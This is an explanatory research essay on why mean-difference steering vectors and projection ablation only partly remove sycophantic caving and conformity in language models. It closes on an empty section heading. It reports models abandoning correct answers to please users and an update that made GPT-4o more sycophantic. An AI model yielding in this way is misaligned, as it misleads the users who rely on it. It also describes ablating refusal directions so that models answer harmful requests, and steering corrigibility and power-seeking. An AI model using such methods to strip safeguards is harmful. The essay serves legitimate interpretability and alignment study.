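# When mean-difference steering fails to remove an unwanted behaviour

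## Social pressure, steering vectors and what removal means

Language models often give up a correct answer when a user questions it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. A user asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. Without giving a reason or any new facts, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 apologised, cited United Nations food statistics and named India, and it named India again when the user asked for a final answer.

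Mean-difference steering is one proposed remedy for this kind of failure. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. Researchers build the vector by subtracting the average activation on examples without the behaviour from the average on examples with it. The method needs no retraining and takes minutes. Whether it removes a behaviour depends on how the model represents and uses that behaviour, and on how one defines removal.

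Sharma and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean that a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. One form is caving, in which the model drops a correct answer when challenged. Another is giving slanted feedback on a poem the user likes. In conformity, a model changes its answer because other agents have given a different one. Both sycophancy and conformity are social-pressure behaviours, meaning that the model changes its answer because of what a user or peers assert or want, without new evidence. Sycophancy came to the general public's attention in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

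How often models yield to pressure varies widely. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15–34%. Pressure from a group can have a larger effect. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer alone, then told them that several peers unanimously preferred a different, wrong answer. The models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. More than four in five of the abandoned answers changed to the one attributed to the peers.

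Deference is only part of why models cave to users. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) first asked a model each question 50 or 100 times to see how stable its answer was, then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. They call yielding to a single user "conformity". GPT-5.4 switched in 5.5–16.6% of cases, depending on the subject, when it had given the same answer every time, and in 16.3–29.9% when its answers had varied. A vector built from a mixed set of caving cases may therefore average over at least two causes, social pressure on a settled answer and uncertainty.

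### The parts of a transformer that matter for steering

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks). Attention heads read the residual stream at the current and earlier positions, which lets them carry information forward through the text. MLPs read it only at the current position. Both add their output to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

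Gaperon, the Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

Two features of this design make steering possible. First, every component adds to the same stream, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 remains available to every later layer, as if an earlier component had written it there. However, the heads and MLPs in those layers do not respond in simple proportion to their input. Second, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, which is why most studies read the model's state there.

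### Building the vector and applying it

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect contrast pairs, meaning inputs that match as closely as possible except that one shows the behaviour and the other does not.
2. Run the model on each input and record the residual stream, h, at one chosen token position. This is usually the last token of the prompt or the token that gives the answer.
3. Repeat this for each layer, and choose a layer by trying the resulting vectors on separate test questions.
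4. Average each group and subtract: v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it).
5. While the model generates text, replace h with h′ = h − αv at the chosen layer. The strength α sets how far to push, and a negative α increases the behaviour.

The quality of a steering vector depends mostly on the pairs used to compute it. If both members of a pair contain the same question, its topic cancels out in the subtraction and what remains should reflect the behaviour. This is easy to arrange for an opinion question, because a researcher can append "agree" to one copy and "disagree" to the other. It is harder for caving, because the researcher has to challenge the model and collect cases where it caves and cases where it keeps its answer, and the questions on which it caves may just be the difficult ones.

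In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged each answer in four ways: with bare doubt, a claim of expertise, an expression of distress and an appeal to what other people think. They compared activations only within questions where the same model had sometimes given in and sometimes kept its answer. That left 48 usable questions for one model and 40 for the other, far fewer than the thousand or more pairs that opinion datasets offer.

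Subtracting αv is additive steering. Projection ablation uses the same vector differently. It measures how much of v an activation contains and deletes exactly that amount:

h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

For example, suppose the average activation is (3, 2) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it. The mean difference is then v = (2, 1), and |v|² = 5. The activation (3, 4) has a dot product with v of 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, so it contains 10/5 = 2 units of v. Additive steering with α = 1 gives (3, 4) − (2, 1) = (1, 3), which still contains one unit. Projection ablation gives (3, 4) − 2×(2, 1) = (−1, 2), which contains none.

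Now suppose the model had started at (−1, 2). Ablation would leave it there. Additive steering would move it to (−3, 1), one unit below zero, although there was nothing to remove.

Ablation, however, can remove too much. In the same example, the average activation without the behaviour, (1, 1), contains 0.6 units of v, so deleting the whole component puts the model below its normal behaviour-free state. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zero is an arbitrary reference point and that typical activations often lie far from it. When they ablated the direction for refusing harmful requests in a recurrent (non-transformer) model, it produced strings of digits and fragments. The same model wrote coherent text when they instead set the component to its behaviour-free average, which would be 0.6 in the example.

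Marshall and colleagues also added a refusal vector to Llama 3 8B at different strengths (α) while it answered two requests. At α = 1, the model refused even to list things to consider in a career change. At α = 0, it helped with the career question and refused a request to build a botnet. The outcome at a given α depended on the activation the prompt had already produced.

### The first sycophancy experiments

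Turner and colleagues had shown earlier in 2023 that the difference in activations between two prompts could steer GPT-2-XL, a small older model, though not for every behaviour or every prompt. Averaging the difference over many pairs of prompts reduces the noise from any single pair. Nina Panickssery, who also published as Nina Rimsky, tried this averaging on sycophancy in the summer of 2023 and described the result in a post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*.

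Panickssery took her pairs from an Anthropic dataset in which a fictional person introduces themselves, states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. In one entry, a doctoral student complains that private firms have too much influence over language-processing research. The sycophantic version of the text ends with "Agree" and the other with "Disagree". She averaged the difference in activations over 5,000 such pairs, at the last token and layer 29 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant.

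Her main test then measured something different, the truthfulness of the model's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding the vector made the answers less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. For example, the model wrote that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill a person when the vector was added, and that the person would be fine when it was subtracted. On a second set of questions, which GPT-4 had written to elicit sycophancy directly, the effect was in the expected direction but weaker.

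Panickssery distinguished "opinion sycophancy", where no answer is correct, from "dishonest sycophancy", where the model repeats a falsehood that the user seems to believe. She took the transfer from the first to the second as a sign of a shared cause. That reading is reasonable, but a reader of the post pointed out that TruthfulQA questions tend to have two salient answers, the popular one and the true one, so a random vector might also switch a model's answer between them. The post had no random-direction control to rule this out.

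In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues published a fuller study, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They built vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or changes from humans), in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The two prompts in each contrast pair contained the same two-option question but ended with different answer letters, and they read the activation at that letter. Steering worked best at layers slightly before the middle of the network. They added the vector at every position after the prompt.

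Steering had a large effect on several behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vectors also changed free-form answers, although they were made from multiple-choice questions. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, which, along with these results, probably helped make the method popular.

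Of the seven behaviours, however, sycophancy responded least to steering in that model's multiple-choice test. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. In free-form answers from the smaller model, both changes went in the intended direction. GPT-4 graded sycophancy from 0 to 10, and the average was 0.58 without steering, 0.26 after subtraction and 1.26 after addition. The unsteered score was already so low that there was little sycophancy to remove. Subtraction raised the larger model's TruthfulQA score only from 0.60 to 0.62, and it lowered the probability of correct MMLU answers from 0.63 to 0.58, an early sign of side effects.

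These experiments showed that a mean-difference vector can shift a model's agreement with stated opinions and, to a small degree, its repetition of popular errors. None of them challenged a model on an answer it had already given, so the case for using steering to prevent caving began as an extrapolation.

Projection ablation became well known through work on refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues deleted a single mean-difference direction from several chat models, which then stopped refusing harmful requests. Their result set the standard for what removal might look like, and later work on caving to social pressure used the same method.

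### Four meanings of removal

Removing a behaviour can mean that its average rate falls, that it falls on every input, that the right behaviour returns, or that nothing wanted is lost with it. The evidence on social pressure shows that these are separate outcomes.

A fall in the average rate is the easiest to show. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, ablated a caving direction in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. On trivia questions that had not been used to find the direction, the share of correct answers that turned into wrong ones after a challenge fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), or roughly a quarter of the original rate. The direction evidently contributes to the behaviour, but most of the behaviour remains after ablation.

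An average also doesn't show how steering affects individual inputs. Suppose a model abandons 40 of 100 correct answers under social pressure before steering and 20 afterwards. Steering may have prevented 20 failures and caused none, or it may have prevented 30 and caused 10 new ones. The second outcome is much worse for someone who relies on steering as a safeguard, and only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish the two. Later trials across many behaviours have examined these effects on individual inputs.

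Removing an unwanted behaviour does not guarantee that the model will do the right thing instead. Aamir and Bin Adil studied two small models and sorted their replies to a challenge into three outcomes: the model kept its correct answer, flipped to a wrong one, or abandoned its answer without committing to another. The flip rates were almost the same, at 41.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 43.1% for Llama-3.2-1B, but Qwen abandoned 1.4% of its correct answers and Llama 8.2%. An intervention that turned every flip into an abandonment would reduce the flip rate to zero without restoring any correct answers.

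The requirement that nothing wanted disappears is usually called specificity, and for caving it has an obvious test. A challenge that makes a model drop a correct answer can also make it repair a wrong one. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, therefore measured two quantities: the cave rate k, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the correction rate c, the share of initially wrong answers that become right. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, the challenge changes accuracy by

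Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Lee steered Qwen3-4B with a vector that points from caved answers towards held ones, which is the caving vector with its sign reversed. At layer 18 and a strength of 8, caving fell from 6.1% to zero, and the correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had almost stopped changing its answers, for better or worse, although the cave rate alone would suggest complete success. Random vectors of the same length had no systematic effect, so the direction itself was responsible. If a, the model's first-answer accuracy on MMLU, is about 0.66, the formula gives a gain from the challenge of roughly 0.7 points before steering and 0.5 after it, which agrees with Lee's finding that accuracy did not change.

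To save computing time, Lee read these answers off without letting the model reason first. The loss could be larger when the model does reason. Given up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, unsteered Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers after a challenge, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

The same trade-off appears when a model is under group pressure and the remedy is a prompt instead of a vector. Hussain and Nielbo scored each remedy for conformity on resistance and receptivity. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it adopts a correct answer from peers after getting the question wrong. On MMLU, the strongest remedy from earlier work, a prompt called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points.

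## What adding one fixed vector can and cannot do

When a steering vector suppresses wanted corrections along with caving, that particular vector may be flawed, and better data could improve it. Or perhaps no fixed vector can separate the two. Telling these cases apart requires some theory.

Mean-difference steering assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the behaviour gets stronger as the activation moves further along that direction. The activation is then h = s·d + everything else, where d is a direction of length 1 and s is the strength of the behaviour on this input. Under this assumption, subtracting αd lowers s by α and changes nothing else.

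The assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide into two claims. The first is that all representations in a language model lie along one-dimensional lines. The second is that the model's state is a sum of a few of the very many representations it has learned. There is good evidence that many features lie along lines. Engels and colleagues cite studies that found directions for the truth of a statement, latitude and longitude, and positions on an Othello board.

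Steering also requires the length along a direction to encode how strongly a concept is present, a property that Braun (2025) calls scalability in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A model could represent a user's objection as a direction even if doubling the length along it didn't represent twice as much pressure from the user.

### Why researchers use the difference between means

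Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that separates the two groups of activations, and use its weights as the steering vector. In a 2023 post on EleutherAI's blog, Nora Belrose gave a reason to prefer the mean difference.

Belrose starts by allowing that a researcher's labels may not match the concept the model uses. Some labels may be wrong, or the model may rely on something related, such as how confident the user sounds. Suppose the model computes its own concept from an activation x with a linear formula, β·x + constant, whose weights β the researcher doesn't know. The argument requires only that this formula predict the researcher's labels better than the best constant guess does.

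Let δ be the mean activation on examples with the behaviour minus the mean on examples without it. If a linear readout with weights β predicts the behaviour better than a constant does, then β·δ must be positive. Otherwise its average output would be no higher on examples with the behaviour than on examples without it, and under the usual loss functions such a readout does no better than a constant. Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 can beat a constant after suitable rescaling. δ is therefore optimal in the worst case, in the sense that adding it raises the readout for every such β, while adding a vector in any other direction lowers the readout for some of them.

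In the earlier example, δ = (2, 1). Adding δ raises a readout with weights (1, 1) by 3, but raises one with weights (1, −1.9) by only 0.1. Adding (1, 2) instead would lower the second readout by 2.8.

The guarantee therefore covers the sign of the change but not its size. It applies to a linear readout, but the model's final answer depends on many nonlinear steps, and it does not rule out changes to other concepts. It also holds for the true means, which a study of caving may have to estimate from a few dozen questions. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI proves a similar result for erasing a concept instead of shifting it.

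If the readout is linear, adding the vector changes it by the same amount, αβ·δ, for every input. Many of the method's failures occur because different inputs need different changes.

### Uneven doses

Suppose a user's objection moves one activation by 1 unit along the caving direction and another by 5. The mean shift is 3. Subtracting it from both activations removes the average shift, but leaves the first 2 units below where it would be without the objection (1 − 3 = −2) and the second 2 units above (5 − 3 = +2).

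The strongly affected input keeps 40% of its original shift. The weakly affected input is now further from caving than it would be with no objection and without steering, which could make the model reject a valid correction. Steering would move an input with no objection to −3.

No other strength does better on average. If dᵢ is the shift on input i, the mean squared error after steering is

Var(d) + (1 − α)² × (mean of d)²

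which is 4 + 9(1 − α)² in this example. It is smallest at α = 1 and never falls below 4, so the typical error can't be less than 2, the standard deviation of the shifts.

In real models the shifts differ in direction as well as size. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed the activation difference separately for each contrast pair across 36 behaviours. These differences pointed in similar directions where steering worked well but were scattered where it worked badly, with some at right angles to the mean. Across all the behaviours, about a third of test answers moved the wrong way.

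### Features that interact

Some behaviours depend on a relation between two features, and a relation can have no mean difference. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the model's own answer, +1 for A and −1 for B, and the second represents the answer the user wants, coded the same way. The user agrees with the model at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and disagrees at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the steering vector is zero. The product of the coordinates still separates the classes perfectly, since it is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement.

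A linear probe would also fail when the mean difference is zero. Belrose showed that any linear formula that beats a constant guess must have a positive dot product with the mean difference, but the dot product of any vector with the zero vector is zero.

No other fixed vector works either, because the two points need different shifts. To turn (1, −1) into a point of agreement, we have to add (0, 2) or (−2, 0), whereas (−1, 1) requires (0, −2) or (2, 0).

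The model may, however, compute the relation itself at a later layer. For example, one neuron could compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and another max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their outputs add up to 2 when the user agrees and 0 when the user disagrees. From that layer on, agreement and disagreement have different means, so a steering vector exists. This may be one reason the choice of layer matters so much in practice.

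### Thresholds inside the network

A neuron that computes max(0, x − b) outputs 0 until its input x exceeds the threshold b. It acts as an internal gate, a part of the network that passes or blocks a signal depending on other inputs. With b = 2, an input of −4 gives an output of 0. Adding 5 raises the input to 1, and the output is still 0. Adding 7 instead raises the input to 3 and the output to 1. An input of 5 gives an output of 3. Subtracting 3 from that input lowers the output to 0, and subtracting more has no further effect. Many current models use smoother functions, but those also have a nearly flat part.

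A neuron's threshold can make a crude vector work. If the earlier shifts of 1 and 5 are the inputs to a neuron with b = 2 that causes caving, its outputs before steering are 0 and 3. After steering, the inputs are −2 and 2, and both outputs are 0. This completely removes the effect of the pressure, although neither input has returned to 0. If the threshold were 1, the strongly affected input would still give an output of 1. Whether the same vector removes all or only part of the effect therefore depends on details of the network that can't be determined from the means.

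Whole networks show a similar pattern. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They found stable regions, where small changes hardly affect the output, and boundaries, where a small change can affect it a lot. The boundaries were sharper with more training and in larger models. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of gates switched along the way, so these regions are much larger than a single neuron could explain.

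In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied the same effect, which they call activation plateaus, in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing their length, then measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect in any direction. In the main example, mean-difference directions for wealth and gender had more effect than random directions at every angle.

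A push along a single mean-difference direction also had more effect than an equally large push along a blend of two. The researchers modelled the response as depending on w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ, where v₁ and v₂ are the sizes of the push along each direction and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p were 2 and the sensitivities were equal, only the total size of the push would matter. They measured p at about 2.3, which implies that an even blend of two equally potent directions needs a push roughly 5% larger to leave the plateau. This supports the idea that mean-difference directions have a special role in the network, but the advantage is small.

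### When the correct answer averages out

A vector can also remove the pressure and still leave the wrong answer. Write the activation under pressure on question i as

hᵢ + m + rᵢ

where hᵢ is the activation without pressure, m is the average shift over all questions, and rᵢ is the part of the shift specific to this question, which averages to zero. The mean-difference vector is m, so subtracting it leaves hᵢ + rᵢ.

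Suppose that part of what pressure does is to replace the correct letter with the one that the user wants. These letters vary from question to question. If each letter is correct as often as it is the user's choice, the replacements cancel in the average, and all the information about the answer ends up in rᵢ. Here is the smallest case, in which the first coordinate records the answer (+1 for A, −1 for B) and the second records pressure:

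| Correct answer | User wants | Without pressure | Under pressure | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| B | A | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |

The shifts are (−2, 2) and (2, 2), and their mean is (0, 2). Subtracting this mean removes every trace of pressure, but both answers are still wrong. The set of steered activations is identical to the set of unpressured ones, so a probe for pressure would wrongly indicate that the intervention had worked perfectly.

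Unbalanced data only hide the problem. If A is always correct and the user always wants B, the mean shift is (−2, 2), and subtracting it restores the right answer. But on a question where B is correct and the user wants A, subtracting the same vector gives (1, 2) − (−2, 2) = (3, 0), which favours A, the wrong answer, more strongly than before. The vector encodes a move from A to B as well as pressure, so subtracting it pushes every answer towards A, whether or not A is correct.

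This derivation applies when pressure has already overwritten the answer at the point where the vector acts. In one causal-tracing experiment on a real model, subtracting the mean vector did not restore the right answer. If the vector acts earlier, the answer may still be present, or attention heads may copy it from earlier in the conversation. Lee's steering of Qwen3-4B at layer 18 stopped caving altogether, so the answer isn't always lost before the vector acts.

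*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a model with 3 million parameters trained on an arithmetic puzzle. The model combines up to six numbers to reach a target and backtracks from dead ends. Linear probes could predict from its activations whether its final answer would be correct. By the end of the solution, their AUROC, the chance that a random successful attempt scores above a random failed one, was about 0.94.

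The researchers then steered the model with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None of these consistently improved its reasoning. The model is tiny and performs only one task, so the result may not carry over to large models. One reason to expect this failure is that the right next move differs from puzzle to puzzle, and a fixed vector can't specify it.

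### Circular features and refusal cones

Each feature so far has had its own line, but Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude, for example, might split into independent parts, which would make it reducible.

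To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and examined the shapes the groups formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay on a circle in calendar order.

Models also use the circle in their calculations. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 right and Llama got 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

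Mean-difference steering can fail if a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle and we want a vector for "one day later". If we build the vector from all seven pairs of consecutive days, from Monday and Tuesday round to Sunday and Monday, every day appears once on each side, so the two means are equal and the vector is zero. A vector built from Monday and Tuesday alone isn't zero, but it points in almost the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday.

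Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples besides their circles and could not say whether more exist. Each circle also lies in a plane, so a two-dimensional intervention can still capture it. The finding is evidence against the claim that every feature is a single line, but not against the rest of the linear representation hypothesis.

Refusal is more like caving than the calendar is. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for directions that cause refusals when added, and that when ablated make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They found cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of several perpendicular vectors in which no weight is negative. Every model they tested,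 from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had refusal cones of up to five dimensions.

If a behaviour has several mechanisms, a vector that averages over them removes only part of each. Suppose one mechanism puts the activation at (2, 0), another puts it at (0, 2), and the activation is at (0, 0) without the behaviour. With equal numbers of examples of each mechanism, the mean difference is (1, 1). Subtracting it from (2, 0) gives (1, −1), as does projection ablation. Half of the active mechanism remains, and the activation now has a negative amount of the other.

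Wollschläger and colleagues did find signs of separate mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, they identified directions where ablating one had little effect on the others or on the mean difference. Ablating four or more of these together made the model answer more harmful requests than ablating the mean difference did. Two directions could be perpendicular without being independent. Ablating one also weakened the other in later layers, because the network's nonlinear steps mix them.

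The researchers optimised all their directions towards the same target responses, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. Their results don't show whether caving has a similar structure, but the four kinds of challenge that Aamir and Bin Adil used, from bare doubt to distress, could plausibly work through different directions.

### Curved representations

Several papers from 2026 examine steering along a straight line when the natural activations lie on a curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes about a fifth of a radius from the centre, where no day lies.

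In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved routes between the average activations for different weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the layer 28 activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve through all seven averages. Along the curve, probability shifted from one day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any day. Across four tasks, involving weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curved route stayed on average 2.8 times closer to the outputs that the model produces naturally.

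But both routes start and end at the same points, so a full step from one average to another can be right even when half a step gives nonsense. For caving, where the model either keeps its answer or drops it, the main risk is that the fixed step is too short or too long for some inputs.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned whether the curve between the days means anything. They found that steering changes the output smoothly only near the end of the network, where Wurgaft and colleagues applied it. When they steered at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed rapidly in between. Moving an activation up to halfway towards the next day shifted the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction off the circle shifted it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate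 states that happen to form a circle.

Weekdays are discrete, so this may not hold for quantities such as colour. Heimersheim also co-wrote both studies of plateaus, so the three studies are not independent. Still, they agree with Wurgaft and colleagues on the point that matters for steering, which is that adding half the vector need not produce half the behaviour.

Straight-line steering can also move the mean of a model's predictions to the intended value while distorting their spread. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a model that was predicting numbers from a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100. They used a mean-difference vector pointing towards a distribution with mean 700. When the mean of the predictions reached 500, their spread was much too large. Steering along the curve kept the distribution's shape roughly intact.

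These tasks involve days and numbers, but Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours more relevant to safety in *Curveball Steering*. They estimated curvature by comparing the straight-line distance between two activations with the shortest route that stays where activations normally occur. The two distances often differed substantially, by amounts that varied between concepts. They also grouped the corrigibility activations into clusters and found that each cluster's best vector was far from the overall mean difference.

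One nonlinear method transforms activations with a polynomial, steers in the transformed space and converts the result back, so the size and direction of the change depend on the original activation. In Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised corrigible answers by 93 points, compared with 2 for linear steering.

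In the Llama model, straight-line steering did better than the curved method on corrigibility and on three of four traits in free-form writing. One of those traits was rudeness, where straight-line steering raised the score by 86 points out of 100 and the curved method raised it by 26. Raval and colleagues demonstrated the scattered directions on corrigibility, so scatter alone doesn't make straight-line steering fail. In a thesis, Braun attributes the unreliability of steering to representations that are too nonlinear for one vector to approximate. That explanation is reasonable, but separate mechanisms or noisy contrast pairs would produce the same scatter.

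### Why strong steering damages output

Increasing α can help when a vector has too little effect, but only up to a point, because training fits a model's weights to the activations that its training text produces. A large enough α gives later layers inputs unlike any that occurred in training, and training does not determine how those layers process such inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues note that scaling a direction too far makes a model's output degenerate.

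Adding a large vector can also damage the model's answers because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention head or MLP. Suppose two questions have the activations (0, 1) and (0, −1), and someone adds 10 units of the vector (1, 0) to both. The results, (10, 1) and (10, −1), become roughly (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) after rescaling to length 1. The difference between the questions has shrunk from 2 to 0.2. As α grows further, the rescaled activations for all inputs become more alike, and the model loses the information it needs to answer.

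Adding a fixed vector moves points in a straight line, which works less well when the points lie on a curved surface. Raval and colleagues tested steering on artificial data, with points on the surfaces of spheres in a 512-dimensional space. On strongly curved surfaces, stronger straight-line steering moved points further from the surface, while a curved steering method left them about a third as far away.

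The useful range of α, the steering strength, is limited on both sides. A small α may leave the activation on a plateau where the output doesn't change, and a large one may overwhelm the model's information about the question. Later layers can also partly cancel the added vector, which leads researchers to use larger values of α.

### What a better vector could repair

Whatever vector one chooses, subtracting it from two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged:

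(h₁ − αv) − (h₂ − αv) = h₁ − h₂

Fixed-vector steering adds the same vector to every activation, which shifts their distribution without changing its shape. A better vector can therefore correct an error that all inputs share, but it can't shift some inputs' activations differently from others at the layer where it is added. The same shift may still affect inputs differently because of thresholds in later layers.

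| Problem | What a better choice could repair | What no single fixed vector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or badly matched pairs | More pairs with closer matches give a better estimate | No limit in principle |
| Uneven doses | The right α removes the average error | Remove the spread, though a threshold may make it harmless |
| Interacting features | A later layer may represent the relation as a direction | Separate the classes at a layer where their means coincide |
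| Thresholds | A larger α or a better-aligned direction may cross them | Suit inputs that lie at very different distances from the threshold |
| Several mechanisms | A strong enough sum of directions may switch them all off | Avoid overshooting on the mechanisms that were inactive |
| Circular features | A vector can link one chosen start to one chosen end | Produce the same change from every starting point |
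| Overwritten answer | Steering earlier may prevent the loss | Restore different answers to different questions |

Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas projection ablation removes however much of the direction each activation contains. Projection ablation still needs a sensible reference point, as Marshall and colleagues showed for refusal. Ablating several directions at once can address a behaviour that has several mechanisms. Neither method restores an answer that has been overwritten, because deleting part of an activation adds no information about the question.

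Fixing this requires an intervention that depends on the input. For instance, one could copy in part of the activation from the model's first answer, before the user objected. *MetaSteer* (2026) takes a more general approach and learns a nonlinear intervention that varies with the context, on the grounds that one global vector can't suit every input if a concept's representation differs between inputs.

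## Steering trials across many behaviours

Early steering studies mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each question separately, for 40 behaviours in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

Most of the questions came from a collection that a language model had written to test other models' opinions, personality and attitudes to risk. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. In the set on short-sightedness, for example, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted.

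Tan and colleagues built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and added it at the last token, using seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. At each multiplier they recorded

m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

and fitted a straight line to the seven values. They call the slope of this line steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of the vector widens the gap in favour of the behaviour by 2 logits. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and the input is "anti-steerable".

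For several behaviours, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Slopes for questions about accepting a neutral change of goals clustered around one clearly positive value, whereas those for questions about short-sightedness formed two separate clusters. Steering at a different layer would not have improved results for the worst behaviours, because a new search over layers nearly always selected the same layer.

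Part of the variation came from the answer format. Suppose a vector favours the behaviour by 1 logit on every question, but also favours the letter A over the letter B by 2 logits. If A is the answer that shows the behaviour, m rises by 1 + 2 = 3. If B shows it, m changes by 1 − 2 = −1. On a test with equal numbers of each, the average change is +1, which looks like success even though m fell on half of the questions.

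Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built their vectors, so a simple preference for one letter should have cancelled out. But the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter depended on the behaviour. Letters and yes/no wording explained much of the variation for some behaviours and little of it for others.

Steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Across behaviours, the rank correlation between steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77. An appendix adds Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and the correlations were high for every pair of models. Poor steering of a given behaviour is therefore unlikely to be specific to one small model. These correlations compare averages, so they don't show whether larger models have fewer reversals.

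The researchers also tested whether vectors built under a neutral prompt still work after an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the neutral prompt usually remained so, with a correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the instruction had changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, although this relationship was weak. Transfer matters for caving because a vector against it has to work in conversations where a user is already changing the model's behaviour.

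### Seven ways to write the contrast pairs

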